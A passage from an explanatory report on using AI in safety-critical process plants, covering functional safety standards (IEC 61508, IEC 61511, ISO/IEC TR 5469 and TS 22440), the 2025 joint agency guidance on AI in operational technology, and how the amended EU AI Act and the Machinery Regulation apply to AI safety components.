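In a cloud-fog system, the plant owner rarely has all the evidence. The owner has the valve tests and drill reports, but the AI supplier has the training data and knows where its model fails. The network operator knows how long its interruptions last, and the cloud provider knows which of its services share a power supply or a login system.

The claim can fail even if every company keeps its promises. Suppose the owner later lets the AI calculate the whole cooling command on a remote server. The reactor stays below 2.1 °C only if no more than about 8 seconds pass between a reading and its effect, and the valve alone takes 6 seconds. The network operator promises a delay of at most half a second in each direction, and the AI supplier promises an answer within a second. The cloud provider's contract allows a one-second pause when it moves a virtual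 machine. In the worst case, these delays total 9 seconds, which exceeds the limit.

Only the owner can add up these figures, so the owner has to be responsible for the top claim. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contract terms that would help. Suppliers should explain how a product uses AI and where the model runs, and tell customers if they discover that the product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Contracts with cloud providers should cover incident response and the right to audit.

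*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. The amended Act will require the provider of a high-risk AI system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools other than general-purpose AI models are exempt.

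A plant operator that buys an ordinary optimiser and turns it into a high-risk system takes over the provider's legal duties. The original supplier must then hand over documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, so a buyer should check for this restriction before signing.

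A large cloud provider is unlikely to show one customer how its login service works, so the plant's owner will not be able to get some evidence. The owner can still design the plant so that no claim depends on that evidence. For example, in the safety case above, the PLC stays in control during a cloud outage of any length.

### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Neither is a law. According to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an introduction by the consultancy Gofore, IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, but companies use it widely and often pay bodies such as the TÜVs to assess components against it.

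Both standards cover a safety system's whole life. Engineers identify the hazards, decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, and assign the function a SIL. They then specify the function, build it, check it against the specification, and maintain it. After any later change, they repeat the steps it affects.

A learned model fits badly at three of these steps. First, a conventional trip has a complete specification, such as "close the valve at 10 °C", but a model that recognises an approaching runaway from 50 signals has only examples, and nobody can write down in advance the right answer for every combination of signals. Second, engineers can estimate how fast a valve wears out, but a trained network's errors don't come from wear. They are present when it is installed and stay hidden until an input triggers them. Third, a system that retrains itself every day would need a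 new assessment every day.

Under IEC 61511, the owner of an ordinary control system not built to the standard may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The rate of half a demand a year in the reactor's safety case is well within this limit. But a supplier that claims its AI will cause a demand only once a century cannot use that claim to justify a weaker trip.

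### Where the standards on AI stand

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually cited as TR 5469, is the main published document on AI in safety functions. It covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions for equipment that an AI controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The third includes the AI-written PLC code described earlier. As a technical report, it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements for a plant to meet.

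The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. For class I, existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review the software. For class II, they are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up for what the standards lack. For class III, nobody has identified an adequate set of methods. An assessor might place the tiny network whose output a verifier proved to stay within 0.02 of 0.05x in class II. A language model would probably belong in class III.

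ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024 deals with controllability, which means whether a person or another system can take over from an AI. Sharma and Pursiainen list its main concerns as observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty and verification. For the reactor, these would mean a display showing which controller is active, a lockout switch beside the PLC, an AI that hands over when its readings make no sense, and timed drills. Controllability does not guarantee safety, however, because the switch could pass every drill and still be no use against a runaway that goes from alarm to trip in 29 seconds.

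ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements, but it was unfinished in 2026. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for Part 1 from the German standards institute DIN, still lists it as a project and describes it as a companion to the existing functional safety standards. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

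The third edition of IEC 61508 is moving toward publication. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and two days later IEC's catalogue entry, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), still listed it as in development. IEC had registered the final draft of Part 2, on hardware and systems, that May. An older forecast in The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* put publication in early 2027. The 2010 edition remains in force until the third is published.

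The new edition depends heavily on TS 22440, which is unfinished. BSI, the British standards body, put a draft of Part 1 out for comment in 2025. Under that draft, the standard applies to class I software as it is, and to class II software only together with the additional requirements of TS 22440. The draft has no such provision for class III. BSI's draft of Part 3, on software, mentions classes II and III but does not make clear what applies to them. The final text may differ. IEC's November summary groups the provisions on AI, human factors and security, and describes them as limited to the hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance.

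According to a note in the draft of Part 1, a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs an AI, whatever class the AI belongs to. A vendor may therefore truthfully advertise that a model "runs on a SIL 3 platform" even if nobody has assessed the model.

The new edition also makes the competence requirements more detailed and adds requirements for how independent the people who check a safety system must be from those who built it. Both matter for AI because few assessors know functional safety and machine learning equally well.

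Operators of process plants will wait longer for a revised standard. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the complete set of IEC 61511 documents on sale since February, still contains the 2016 edition of Part 1 with its 2017 amendment.

### Certifying the AI or the layers around it

An owner can try to have the AI certified as part of a safety function, or claim no safety credit for it and rely on certified layers around it. In the second case, the risk calculation counts the AI as a possible cause of hazardous events but not as protection against them.

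A supplier that wants SIL 2 for a model that detects runaways and orders the trip must show that the model fails in at most 1 demand in 100. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 demands without a failure. Tests can provide that evidence for a shut-off valve, because a test closure is much like a real one, but 300 simulated runaways are evidence only about the kinds of runaway that somebody thought to simulate. The supplier must also freeze the model, because retraining would invalidate the result.

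This route is expensive but sometimes unavoidable. A camera system needs machine learning to distinguish a person from a pallet, and the layer that stops the robot cannot work without it.

The route without safety credit uses methods that assessors already know. It requires a second sensor, a second valve and regular tests, and it causes some unnecessary shutdowns. The limits on the AI also reduce what it can achieve. When the reactor is 1.5 °C too hot, the PLC commands 0.075 of extra cooling, so an AI that may change this by up to 0.02 can adjust only about a quarter of the extra cooling.

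It also has two weaknesses. It requires layers that are independent of the AI and of each other, which is easy to get wrong, as the shared engineering account shows. It also requires simple equipment that can bring the process to a safe state. Stopping the feed makes the reactor safe, but shutting off a city's water may create a new danger.

Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and found the same idea, which they call containment: the surrounding architecture limits what an untrusted AI can do. It was one of four ways organisations established trust, alongside operational, engineering and statistical ones. The interviews were about generative AI in software development, so they show that software practitioners are familiar with the approach but are not evidence that it works in a chemical plant.

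The approvals certifiers had granted by 2026 favour the layered design. TÜV's approval of the Siemens fail-safe virtual PLC covers conventional safety software. Public evidence is lacking that a certifier has accepted a trained model inside a process plant's trip function. If a thermometer can detect the danger in a reactor, its owner has little reason to be the first to try. An owner whose supplier offers a certified AI should check which function, model version and operating conditions the certificate covers.

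### The joint guidance of December 2025

In the absence of a finished standard, the most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote it with the NSA's AI Security Center, the FBI and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It has four principles:

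- Understand AI, including its particular risks in a plant, how to develop it securely and what staff need to learn about it.
- Consider whether AI belongs in the plant at all, given the business case, the sensitivity of the data and the role of suppliers.
- Establish governance and assurance, with clear responsibilities, testing and attention to regulation.
- Embed oversight and failsafe practices, so that people can monitor the AI and the plant can run without it.

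The second principle is easy to skip when a supplier has already built AI into a product. Under this principle, owners should integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks, as NSA (2025) put it in its announcement.

The guidance is voluntary. The agencies "encourage" owners and operators to follow it, and it carries no penalty. They acknowledge that current international AI standards are broadly written for business IT rather than for plants, a gap the guidance cannot fill. The three documents they recommend, all from the European standards body ETSI, cover the security of AI models and their data, not functional safety. The agencies add that AI may not meet the safety standards that plants require, and they leave open whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial use.

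The guidance works well as a checklist for a safety case because most of its advice corresponds to one of the five claims. However, following it does not show that a plant is safe enough. For example, a plant that set the reactor's threshold for leaving AI control at 9.9 °C would still have followed all of the advice.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, and most of the argument in industry is about the term "safety component". The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as well as components whose failure would endanger them. It excludes AI that only optimises performance, saves labour or controls quality, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

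The reactor's optimiser is hard to classify because its purpose, saving cooling water, points to an exemption, but it can also cause a runaway if nothing stops it. The owner could argue that its failure endangers nobody because independent protection layers would prevent a runaway. A regulator could reply that those layers are there because the failure is dangerous. The safety case would be the main evidence for either side.

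A system that is a safety component is high-risk only if it also falls into one of two groups, which have different dates.

| AI safety component | Main rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| In the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| In a product under other listed EU safety laws, such as pressure equipment, if that product needs third-party assessment | AI Act together with the product law | 2 August 2028 |
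| In machinery | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |

An AI controller for a chemical reactor is not in the first group, though an identical controller at a waterworks might be. The reactor's controller could fall into the second group if a manufacturer sold it as a safety component of the pressure vessel.

The infrastructure rules were originally due on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them because the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up enforcement authorities. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This test is clear for a pump, but if a supplier retrains an AI model every month, the supplier and the authorities will have to agree on when retraining counts as a significant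 design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act does not prohibit fully automatic operation. Providers of high-risk systems must document them, make them robust, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. They must also design the systems so that competent people can oversee them, where appropriate with built-in limits that the AI cannot override. A PLC that accepts only a change of 0.02 is one such limit.

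### Machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to robots, production lines and software sold as a safety component (IoT M2M Council, *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*). Under the regulation, an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour.

Before the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act, an AI that kept a robot from hitting people could have fallen fully under both that Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's annex, so only a few of the Act's articles apply to it. In principle, a manufacturer no longer needs a separate assessment under each law, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an analysis by EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body.

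The European Commission must still add the requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that the effect will depend on what those acts contain. A manufacturer that sells a robot with an AI vision system in March 2027 will therefore have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements before the detailed AI requirements exist. No harmonised standards for AI are available under the regulation yet, but manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act once they appear.

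The delegated acts must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, human oversight, quality management, logging, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. That list does not include AI suppliers' duty to share information by written agreement. Unless the Commission adds this duty, a robot maker that needs test results from its vision model's supplier will have to negotiate for them.
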